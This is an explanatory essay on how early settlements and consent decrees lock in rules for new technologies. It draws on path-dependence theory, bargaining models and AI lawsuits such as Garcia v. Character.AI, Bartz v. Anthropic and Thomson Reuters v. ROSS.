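# How early settlements and consent decrees lock in the governance of emerging technologies

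## What settlements, consent decrees and lock-in are

When a company's product causes widespread harm, US public authorities often negotiate with the company over what it must pay and how it must behave, and sign a deal before any court makes a final ruling. Such a deal can last for decades. In November 1998, the four largest US cigarette makers ended a wave of state lawsuits by signing the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They accepted limits on their advertising and promised yearly payments with no end date. South Carolina's share for 2026 was $63.1 million, bringing the state's total since 1998 to $2.1 billion, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson announces state receives more than $63 million* (2026).

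### The legal instruments

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute without a final ruling on who was right. On its own it is a contract, so a party that breaks it can be sued for breach. Governments mostly want something firmer, such as a consent decree (or consent judgment), which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order so that the judge can punish a breach as contempt. A consent order is a settlement that an agency adopts as its own binding order, without needing a court to issue it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is one agency that does this. An assurance of voluntary compliance is a written promise to a US state's attorney general, the chief legal officer who can sue companies on the state's behalf. It ends an investigation, usually with less court involvement than a decree.

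| Instrument | Who signs | Who approves | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with no order behind it | The parties | Usually nobody, though a judge must approve a class action deal | Either party, by suing for breach |
| Consent decree | The parties | A judge | The court, usually when the plaintiff complains of a breach |
| Consent order | The company and the agency's staff | The head of the agency, or its commissioners by vote | The agency; for an FTC order, a federal court can impose civil penalties |
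| Assurance of voluntary compliance | The company and the attorney general | Often nobody; some states require a court filing or a judge's approval | The attorney general, under the state's consumer law |

The categories overlap. The 1998 tobacco settlement is a contract between companies and attorneys general, and state courts also entered consent decrees to put it into effect.

The exchange is much the same whatever the form. The company accepts injunctive terms, the parts of a settlement that require or forbid conduct, and usually pays as well. In return, the plaintiff gives a release, a promise not to sue again over the conduct the settlement covers. If several parties are bargaining, one may insist on a parity clause (also called a most-favoured-nation clause), which adjusts its deal if another party gets a better one. The obligations last until their end date, called the sunset, unless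 a court or agency cancels the order or ruling first, which is called vacatur.

Settlements and consent decrees leave the legal question without a reasoned answer. Courts build doctrine, the body of legal rules that guides later cases, by deciding disputes and giving reasons, especially on appeal. A judge who approves a consent decree decides only whether the deal is acceptable, not what the law required of the company.

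### How an early accident becomes a lasting result

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later ones easier or harder, so the order of events affects the outcome. Its best-known model is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a condition economists call increasing returns. He showed that chance can commit an economy to one technology, which may not be the best and which ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of cars arriving on an island with no rule of the road. Drivers pick sides at random until one side happens to get ahead, and then everyone drives on that side.

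In a simple example of lock-in, newcomers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two options, A and B. Some value A at 10 and B at 5, and the others value A at 5 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 to its value for everyone who comes later. Once one option is three adopters ahead, its lead is worth 6, more than the difference of 5 in taste, so even newcomers who prefer the other option choose it.

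Now suppose that three A-lovers arrive first and three B-lovers follow. The first three take A. The fourth person prefers B but takes A, because A is now worth 5 + 6 = 11 to them and B is worth only 10. Everyone after them also takes A. If the same six people arrive in the reverse order, everyone takes B. If the two kinds alternate, neither option gets far enough ahead to win. If each arrival is equally likely to be either kind, A and B start with even odds, but A's chance of winning rises to two in three if the first arrival is an A-lover, and to five in six if the second is too.

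Reversal also becomes more expensive over time. A subsidy of just over 1 will bring the next B-lover back to B when A is three adopters ahead, but it takes more than 15 when A is ten ahead.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that real markets often lock in the worse option. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* takes up a table of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once more than thirty people have adopted it. If adopters know the table and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If they don't, someone who does know can profit by steering them to B. In one version, the options are two sites for industry. The landowner at the better site could spend up to 2,090 to attract the first firms, compared with 1,450 for the rival, and so could overcome the site's early disadvantage.

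### Politics and law

That argument depends on somebody owning the better option, so it is weaker for rules. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, pointed out that nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital to build one. He reserved the term "path dependence" for processes in which the cost of switching to a once-plausible alternative rises over time. He took from Arthur four conditions that produce such processes: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner.

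Settlements have similar sources of lock-in. Officials and companies both build staffs around the terms. Virginia's attorney general, for instance, has a Tobacco Enforcement Section that enforces the 1998 agreement and its accompanying statutes, according to the office's *Virginia receives nearly 110 million for its diligent enforcement* (2026). Lawyers learn what a regulator will accept, and a firm that expects its rivals to sign similar terms has less reason to hold out for different ones.

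Pierson also thought that political arrangements are harder to reverse than market ones. Bad institutions seldom face competitors that could replace them. Their performance is hard to measure, so people argue about whether they have failed. Politicians often have short time horizons, and the rules for changing institutions generally favour the status quo.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in *Path Dependence in the Law* that the practice of following earlier decisions makes the common law path dependent by design, because each ruling raises the probability that the next will take a particular form. She thought the drawbacks could be serious enough that courts should sometimes follow precedent less strictly. A precedent comes with reasons that a later judge can examine and reject, whereas a settlement shapes what follows without giving any. John Bell stressed in *Path Dependence and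 Legal Development* that law does break with its past, and that the scope for changing a rule depends heavily on how many other parts of the law rely on it.

### Telling persistence from lock-in

Many old arrangements survive because they work. The political scientist Scott Page complained in *Path Dependence* (2006) that the concept had grown to cover almost any process in which someone could find increasing returns, and a careless user could apply it to every long-lived settlement. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases. An early choice may bind people without harming them, it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct with a net benefit. They consider only the last a real failure.

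Lock-in here means that an arrangement persists because leaving it is costly, even where people would now prefer an alternative. This is looser than economists' strictest usage. A reference article carried by FindLaw applies the word only where a better option exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. The looser sense suits settlements because the parties often negotiate the cost of leaving.

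A term is locked in when the parties would not choose it again if they were starting over today, but would lose too much by leaving it. If they would choose it again, the term simply persists, however hard it is to escape. If they would not choose it again and would lose little by leaving it, inertia more likely explains its survival, and the term may not last.

The blank page matters because people who have spent years adapting to a rule will often defend it for that reason alone. The parties may also answer differently. A Baltimore court has ruled that tobacco companies may not cut their payments to Maryland to cover whatever they come to owe the city of Baltimore in a separate lawsuit, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds*. Presumably Maryland would agree to that restriction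 today and the companies would not. The public takes no part in the negotiations, and a term that satisfies both signatories may still serve it badly, so the first question has to be asked on its behalf too.

### What carries lock-in

The Maryland dispute is an example of lock-in through binding text. The wording of the 1998 agreement decided a dispute that arose decades later. To get out of the agreement, a party needs the other side's consent or a court's permission, and the legal standards for that permission are demanding.

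Money and investment lock in a settlement differently, by giving people who never signed it an interest in its terms. The yearly tobacco settlement payments depend on the number of cigarettes sold (LexingtonKY.news, *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*, 2026), and some governments have sold bonds to be repaid from future payments. Bondholders therefore have a stake in cigarette sales. *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment* (Lerner, June 2026) describes the first default on such bonds, by a corporation that Nassau County, New York, had set up to issue them. According to the county's audit, the corporation's survival depended on restructuring the debt. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the payment terms now would have to deal with creditors as well as the states and the companies.

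Imitation is the least binding of the three carriers. About 50 more tobacco companies have since signed the 1998 agreement, and its text binds them. A company can also copy terms it never signed, because a regulator has already accepted them and new ones would be riskier. No court can cancel this practice, but nobody can enforce it either, and a company may quietly drop a copied term that it finds too expensive.

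### The timing problem

Early choices are easier to change than late ones, which gives governments a reason to act early. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can control it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and controlling it is slow and expensive. In the A and B example, nobody has much evidence about which option is better at the point when a subsidy of 1 is enough.

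Recent legal scholars disagree about which half of the dilemma should worry lawmakers more. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues for waiting. New technologies, he argues, provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the resulting laws are brittle and tend to protect the largest firms. For example, after Mississippi passed a 2024 law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, another, said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need, and that agencies find their detailed rules hard to update. He would rely on general law, such as fraud and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and let courts adapt it case by case. His historical evidence comes from past scares over things like comic books and video games. These are good evidence that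 lawmakers overreact, but they don't show how often lawmakers have acted too late.

Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict digital rules need not hold back innovation. She attributed Europe's technological lag behind the United States mainly to other causes, including fragmented markets and a shortage of risk capital. But she too accepts that badly timed regulation can freeze early designs in place, and she suggests ways to avoid this. Both sides therefore worry about lock-in, but they disagree about how often early law causes it and whether general law is adequate in the meantime.

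Settlements don't fit either position well. They can come as early as any statute and have terms as specific, but they don't go through a legislature's hearings and votes. They also weaken Dickinson's preferred alternative, because courts can adapt general law only through cases that reach a ruling, and each settlement removes one of those cases. Dickinson also warns that agencies worn down by rulemaking procedures turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and challenge.

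Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later. How easily a settlement can be corrected depends largely on whether its drafters include a sunset clause, how long they make the release last, and whom they allow to request changes.

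## Why disputes over new technology settle before courts decide the law

A settlement can set the rules for a new technology only if both sides prefer it to a judgment. They usually do, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a plaintiff sues a company for $100m and has a 30% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10m. On average, the plaintiff would win $30m at trial and keep $20m after costs, so it is better off accepting any offer above $20m. The company would lose an average of $30m plus $10m in costs, so it is better off paying any amount up to $40m. Any settlement between $20m and $40m therefore suits both sides, and that $20m range equals their combined trial costs.

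The example so far assumes that the ruling affects nobody else. But a company that sells the same product to millions of people will probably face the same legal question again. If losing would also set a precedent that costs the company $500m in other cases, a 30% chance of losing adds $150m to its expected loss, and the most it would pay to settle rises to $190m. A plaintiff with no other cases will still accept $20m, so there is far more room for a deal, and the company may pay more than the whole claim to avoid a ruling.

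The prospect of a favorable precedent can also push a case to trial. Suppose that winning would give the same company a precedent worth $300m. The company has a 70% chance of winning, so the precedent has an expected value of $210m. This lowers the most it would pay to settle from $190m to minus $20m, meaning it would settle only if it were paid at least $20m. The plaintiff also wants at least $20m, so the case goes to trial.

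With these stakes fixed, the result depends on the odds:

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the company will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | minus $200m | Trial |
| 30% | $20m | minus $20m | Trial |
| 35% | $25m | $25m | Break-even |
| 50% | $40m | $160m | Settlement |
| 70% | $60m | $340m | Settlement |

A company fights the cases it will probably win and settles the ones it will probably lose. If it does this for years, most of the rulings on its conduct will come from cases it chose to fight.

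### Playing for rules

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into "repeat players", such as insurers and large companies, and "one-shotters", such as an injured customer, who go to court once and care mainly about the immediate result. Repeat players can accept losing particular cases if the rules move their way. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* summarises his argument that they may settle, often quietly, when they expect an unfavourable verdict or rule.

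Repeat players also have a reason to resist settling, because a company that pays one claimant easily may face higher demands from the next. In the first example, if paying would encourage further claims costing $30m, the most the company would pay drops from $40m to $10m, and no deal is possible.

Some plaintiffs are also repeat players, including the state attorneys general who settled with Meta in 2026. Suppose a favourable precedent would be worth $500m to a plaintiff, the same amount it would cost the company. The lowest settlement the plaintiff would accept rises by $150m, to $170m, and the settlement range becomes $170m to $190m. The two sides can still settle, but the price now includes the value of the precedent. A one-shot plaintiff might accept $20m and give up the same precedent for nothing. Other people with similar claims, who could have used the precedent, have no say in the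 settlement.

Research supports part of this. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reviews many studies, most comparing organisations with individuals, in which repeat players do better in court. But better lawyers and more money could produce the same pattern, so win rates alone are not enough to conclude that selective settlement has shaped the rules.

### Which cases reach trial

Some cases go to trial even though neither side cares about precedent, because the two sides disagree about the odds. In the first example, $100m is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10m. If the plaintiff thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the company puts that chance at 30%, the plaintiff will want at least $50m and the company will pay no more than $40m. They can settle only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the company's by no more than 20 percentage points.

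Priest and Klein (1982) explain such gaps in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. In their model, each side estimates, with some error, how the defendant's conduct compares with the legal standard. If a driver hits a pedestrian while doing 90 miles an hour past a school, both sides expect the pedestrian to win, even if they misjudge the speed slightly. If the speed was close to what a court would call careless, small errors can lead each side to expect to win. Trials therefore come disproportionately from close cases, and plaintiffs should win about half of them when both sides have the same amount at stake. When the defendant has more to lose, it settles more of its weak cases and should win more than half of those that go to trial, which fits Galanter's account.

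In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee found lasting support for the general insight that tried cases are not a representative sample of disputes. But most later models and most of the evidence do not support the prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials.

A reasoned ruling also helps people who had no part in the case. The Chicago scholars Landes and Posner treated precedents as a capital stock that yields information people use to predict the law. Each decision adds to the stock, but it loses value as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee, such as a new technology. In principle, litigation repairs the loss, because people with poor information about the law disagree more, and their disagreements lead to trials that produce new precedents.

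Litigants pay for a trial, but most of the benefit of the resulting precedent goes to people outside the case. Landes and Posner saw the same problem with private judges such as arbitrators, who have little reason to write opinions for people who are not paying them. Two parties negotiating a settlement have even less reason to care that no opinion will be written.

Uncertainty about a new technology should therefore make trials more likely, while the size of the precedent makes a nervous defendant more willing to settle. An early ruling by a trial judge often determines whether the case settles. It brings the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning closer together. A ruling against the defendant may also raise that chance from 30% to 50%, and a company that wanted a trial will then pay up to $160m to avoid one. Two prominent AI lawsuits ended soon after rulings of this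 kind.

### Garcia: speech or product

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

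In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was speech, although she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The classification matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, whereas the Constitution protects a speaker against many kinds of claim.

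Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available when ABC17 News reported on the deals.

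No appeals court therefore decided in Garcia whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, whether a chatbot app is a product under liability law, or where a defect in the app's design ends and the content of a conversation begins. Judge Conway answered these questions only provisionally, because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims were true. Her order also does not bind other district judges.

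The bargaining model fits these events. A loss on appeal would have exposed Google and every other chatbot company to similar claims, and the May ruling made a loss look more likely. But a win would have been valuable too, and nobody outside the negotiations knows what odds the defendants gave themselves. Like any defendant, they also had reason to avoid a jury trial about a child's death. Garcia is consistent with Galanter's argument but is not strong evidence for it.

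### Bartz: training and piracy

Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, a federal district judge in San Francisco, held that using books to train Anthropic's Claude models was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library, and sent the piracy claims towards trial. On 17 July he certified a class of copyright owners for those claims, according to drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025).

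Certification raised the amount at stake. The class list eventually covered 482,460 works, and US copyright law lets owners claim a fixed sum for each infringed work, ordinarily at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the whole list, that comes to between about $362m and $72bn. A jury was unlikely to award the top figure, but even a 2% chance of it meant an expected loss of about $1.4bn. The parties signed a term sheet in August 2025, and the settlement was $1.5bn, or roughly $3,000 a work.

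The plaintiffs also had reasons to settle. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), they could have lost at trial, and class members would then have received nothing. Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to review the class certification, and both sides had finished their written arguments on that request when they settled. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

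Bartz left three questions that the Ninth Circuit might have answered:

- Is it fair use to train a generative model, one that produces new text, on copyrighted books?
- If a company downloads pirated books, can it defend the downloading by pointing to a later, lawful use?
- Can the owners of hundreds of thousands of different books sue together as one class?

Anthropic had won on the first question, and an appeal could only have put that win at risk. Silicon Canals reported that the ruling survives as a district court decision that binds nobody outside the case. Other AI companies can cite it, but other judges can reject it.

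The release leaves some claims that courts could still decide. Class members gave up claims about past copying of their listed works for use as AI inputs, but kept any claims about what the models produce and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 on. Owners of 1,802 works also opted out in time.

Even so, the pending proceedings may not produce the missing rulings. Two law firms have appealed over fees, and a class member has appealed over fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). None of the appeals concerns fair use. Authors who opted out and sued separately have agreed with Anthropic to hold private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). The court's local rules require litigants to choose some form of dispute resolution, so this agreement does not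 mean that they will settle, but their case could also end without an opinion.

### ROSS: a defendant with little left to lose

One dispute over AI training did reach an appeals court. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built an AI search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 practice memos, each pairing a legal question with good and bad answers from real opinions. ROSS trained its system on those memos.

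Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first refused to decide the fair-use question without a trial. In 2025 he reversed himself and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and had no fair-use defence. He conceded that the issues were hard under existing precedent, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) recounts. At the parties' request, he let them appeal two questions before the case ended: whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and whether ROSS's use was fair.

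On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes showed a creative spark and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. The judge called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing opinions.

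The companies in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* had different incentives from those in Garcia and Bartz. ROSS had closed in early 2021, and Sag (2025) described it as bankrupt and its technology as a niche application. It had no continuing business for a bad precedent to damage, and presumably little money to offer in a settlement. Thomson Reuters still sells Westlaw and has trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes, so it had good reason to want a legal rule.

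Suppose instead that the defendant in the bargaining model has only $5m left, and the plaintiff would gain $100m elsewhere from a favourable precedent. With a 30% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects $1.5m in damages and $30m from the precedent, less $10m in costs. It will not settle for less than $21.5m, which the defendant cannot pay.

As a result, the first appellate decision on AI training concerns a defunct search company, and the much larger question about generative models is still open. Lawyers disagree about how far the court's reasoning extends. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued on behalf of copyright owners that the reasoning also bears on generative systems. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the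 doctrine that denies protection when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

They can argue about this because the court published its reasons. ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and ROSS plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

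### Against settlement

The best-known objection to settling, *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984), predates all these cases. Fiss was responding to reformers who saw trials as a costly failure and wanted courts to encourage settlements. He thought they misunderstood the purpose of courts.

Part of Fiss's complaint was about unequal resources. A poor plaintiff may lack the information to predict the result, need money immediately, or be unable to afford a trial. In the first example, a plaintiff who cannot raise $10m cannot credibly threaten to go to court and may accept much less than $20m. Fiss thought a judge could offset some of this inequality at trial.

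Class actions partly solve this problem. The lawyers for the Bartz authors reported working more than 22,000 hours on claims worth about $3,000 each, and their fee came out of the settlement fund. Few authors could have pursued such claims alone. Garcia sued without a class, and because the terms of her settlement are undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell how well she bargained.

Fiss also doubted that the people who sign a settlement can always speak for those it binds. Lawyers for a large group, for example, have interests of their own. The Bartz figures are fairly reassuring on this point. By April 2026 claimants had come forward for 91.3% of the listed works, and the court had received only 350 valid opt-outs and 54 objections or comments. People outside the class had no standing to object, but they kept their claims. They lost the chance of a ruling, which mattered to authors whose books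 were not on the list and to every other company that trains models.

That loss was central to Fiss's argument. He held that judges exist to interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and to give them force, and that settlement prevents them from doing so. The parties may make peace while the injustice continues. One Bartz objector wanted the court to make the parties go to trial. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection, citing the risks of an adverse ruling, years of appeals and changes in the defendant's finances.

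Issacharoff and Klonoff replied in *The Public Value of Settlement* that settlements can also serve the public, and the AI cases offer some support. Settling was cheaper and much faster than litigating to the end. Anthropic and the authors agreed to terms a year after the authors sued, while the case against ROSS is still going after six years. Settling also removed the risk of total loss. Even a huge verdict might not have survived an appeal, since courts have questioned whether very large statutory awards to a class are constitutional. A defendant can also run out of money before it pays. ROSS, for example, closed years before the courts ruled against it.

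Settlements can also reveal information if their terms are disclosed. The Bartz agreement is public, so authors and AI companies now know that one defendant paid $3,000 per pirated book. Other families learned little from the Garcia deal except that the defendants preferred not to continue litigating. Even a public price is a poor substitute for a legal rule. The $3,000 reflects piracy and the damages available for it, so it does not help anyone decide whether a company may train a model on a book it has bought.

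The replies to Fiss are strongest where the law is already clear and the claimant mainly needs compensation. They are weakest for new technologies, where there are few precedents and a judicial opinion would help many people who cannot pay the litigants to obtain one. That is a reason to want some cases to reach judgment, though it is hard to ask a grieving parent or an unpaid author to keep litigating for the benefit of others.

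Fiss also worried about what happens after the parties sign. A judge who has held a trial knows what the company did and why it was wrong, so can enforce an order or adapt it to new facts, but a judge who has only approved a consent decree has little to work from except the bargain itself. This hardly matters in Bartz, since the deal mostly involves a payment and the destruction of pirated files. It matters far more in a decree that governs a company's conduct for years, because one side will eventually ask the judge to change it.

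## What makes a settlement binding and hard to change

The legal form of a settlement affects what can happen to a company that breaks it and what the company must do to get out of a term.

### From signature to enforcement

Lawyers for the two sides negotiate a consent decree, file it with the court, often on the same day as the complaint, and ask a judge to sign it. The court then keeps authority over the case for as long as the decree lasts. A plaintiff who believes the company has broken a term can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, but must normally prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence. The judge can impose fines that mount until the company complies, or order it to compensate the people it harmed. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not hold a party in civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred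 its conduct. Vague terms are therefore hard to enforce.

When parties settle by private contract instead of a consent decree, a federal court that has dismissed the case generally cannot enforce the settlement unless it expressly kept the power to do so (*Kokkonen v. Guardian Life*, 1994). If it did not, the wronged party has to file a new lawsuit, usually in state court.

FTC staff negotiate the order with the company, which signs an agreement waiving its right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners then vote on whether to accept the agreement, normally publish it for 30 days of public comment, and vote again on whether to make the order final. If the company breaks the order, the FTC or the Justice Department can sue for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation.

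A class settlement binds people who never negotiated it, so it needs more steps. A judge gives preliminary approval, the lawyers notify class members, and the members can object or, in most cases about money, opt out. If the judge grants final approval after a hearing, the release binds every member who did not opt out.

An assurance of voluntary compliance often takes effect as soon as the company and the attorney general sign it. In Texas, the attorney general may reopen the matter at any time. If the company breaches the assurance, the state still has to bring a case, but the breach counts as initial proof that the company violated the state's consumer law.

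The legal force of a memorandum of understanding, such as the one OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in 2025, depends on its wording. If the wording shows that the parties meant to make a contract, either party can sue over a breach. Otherwise the attorney general's main leverage is the power to bring the case that the memorandum put aside.

| Instrument | Approval | Usual length | Enforcer | Penalty for breach | Route to change |
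|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | Judge | Negotiated; ten years is common in federal antitrust cases | The plaintiff, through the court | Contempt: fines, compensation, tighter terms | Joint request, or proof of changed circumstances |
| FTC consent order | Commissioners' vote | 20 years for most consumer protection orders | FTC or Justice Department, in federal court | Civil penalties per violation | Petition to the FTC, or reopening by the FTC |
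| Class settlement | Judge, after notice and a hearing | Payments finish within a few years; conduct terms vary | Class lawyers | Damages, or contempt if the terms are in a court order | New agreement and a judge's approval |
| Assurance of voluntary compliance | Attorney general; in some states a court | Varies; some have no end date | Attorney general | Varies by state; often a stronger case under consumer law | Agreement with the attorney general |
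| Memorandum of understanding | The signatories | Whatever the text sets | The signatories | Contract remedies, or a revived investigation | Signed amendment |

### How little a judge reviews

Judges rarely hear arguments against a consent decree, because both parties want it approved. They also have limited grounds for refusing one. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a $285m settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup because he had no proven or admitted facts by which to judge it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had asked for too much. It said a judge should check that such a decree is lawful, clear, free of collusion and related to the complaint, and that its injunctive terms do not harm the public interest, but should leave the agency to decide whether the deal is a good one.

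Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 to increase scrutiny of federal antitrust decrees. *Mocking the Public Interest* recounts Congress's concern that corruption might taint settlements that courts routinely rubber-stamped. The Justice Department must file a competitive impact statement explaining the alleged violation and the proposed remedy. Under the U.S. Code (2011), it must also summarise the terms in newspapers on seven days over two weeks, starting at least 60 days before the decree takes effect. After it responds to public comments, the judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest.

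The Act's original text appeared to call for an independent decision by the judge. But in a 1995 case about Microsoft, appeals judges told trial judges to consider only the charges the government had chosen to bring, and to reject a decree on those charges only if it would make a mockery of judicial power. In 2004 Congress found that limiting review in this way misconstrued the Act, and it amended the Act to require judges to consider a list of factors that had been optional. The same amendment confirmed that a judge need not hold an evidentiary hearing or let anyone intervene. A federal judge in Washington concluded in 2007 that the amendment had changed little, and the Justice Department has relied on that reading ever since.

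Judges examine class settlements more closely, since the lawyers who negotiate them have their own fees at stake. Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to find that the deal is fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge looks at how well the lawyers represented the class, whether they bargained at arm's length, and what members receive compared with the cost, risk and delay of a trial. That comparison concerns only the class, so the judge has little reason to consider the precedent lost by settling. A judge who dislikes one term can reject the whole deal but cannot rewrite it.

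### A decree can go further than a verdict

Companies can agree to duties that a court could not have imposed on them. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), also known as *Local No. 93*.

In 1980 the Vanguards, an organisation of Black and Hispanic firefighters, sued the city of Cleveland over discrimination in promotions. The city had been losing similar cases for eight years and chose to bargain. The judge allowed the firefighters' union to join the case, and he was angry that the city and the Vanguards had negotiated the first draft without it. Forty hours of supervised negotiation produced a new version with more promotions for everyone, but union members voted it down 660 to 89. The city and the Vanguards then submitted a very similar decree without the union. It required 66 immediate promotions to lieutenant, split evenly between minority and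 other firefighters, and the judge approved it.

The union argued that federal employment law did not let a judge order promotions for people who had not personally suffered discrimination, and that consent could not cure this. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The obligations in a decree come from the parties' agreement, it reasoned, so a limit on what judges may impose does not apply to them. The Court set some outer limits:

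- The decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear.
- Its terms must fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law behind it.
- The parties may not agree to break the law.

It also held that the union had a right to present evidence and objections but could not block the deal by withholding consent. But the decree could not impose duties on the union or extinguish its claims.

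A court today might strike down Cleveland's racial quotas on other grounds, but the rule about decrees is still useful to regulators. An attorney general with a modest deception claim can use a decree to obtain outside audits or design changes that no statute requires, as long as they relate to the complaint. Because a decree can require more than the law does, it is poor evidence of what the law requires of other companies.

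### Changing a decree over an objection

The strictest test for changing a consent decree comes from *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). In 1920 the federal government accused the largest meatpackers of monopolising food supplies, and they consented to a decree that kept them out of the grocery trade. Ten years later they asked for permission to sell groceries wholesale, and a trial judge agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that, whether or not the decree had been right to begin with, the packers needed a "clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions" to change it. He found that the reasons for the ban had not gone away.

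Courts also read decrees literally. In 1971 the government relied on the same 50-year-old decree to challenge Greyhound, a bus company with food businesses, for buying control of the packer Armour. The Supreme Court held that the decree stopped Armour from entering other food trades but did not stop a company already in those trades from owning Armour. The Court explained that a decree has no purpose of its own, because its terms reflect what parties with opposing purposes had the bargaining power to obtain.

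Sixty years after *Swift*, the Supreme Court relaxed the test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about a Boston jail. Inmates awaiting trial had sued over conditions in 1971, and a 1979 decree provided for a new jail with single cells. The Justice Department told the Court that in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 200 cells. The lower courts refused under the *Swift* standard, and the Supreme Court sent the case back with a more flexible one.

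Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to modify a decree must first show a significant change in facts or law. A change can qualify if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if it makes the decree unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or if it means that enforcing the decree would harm the public interest. A change that the party expected when it signed ordinarily does not qualify. The new terms must then be tailored to the problem the change created, and the judge may not cut the decree back to the legal minimum.

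*Rufo* concerned institutional reform litigation, which restructures public bodies such as jails and schools. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found lower courts divided over whether *Rufo*'s easier test also covered other decrees, including antitrust ones. Several appeals courts have since applied it to commercial decrees. A company still has to prove that something important has changed, not just that it regrets the bargain.

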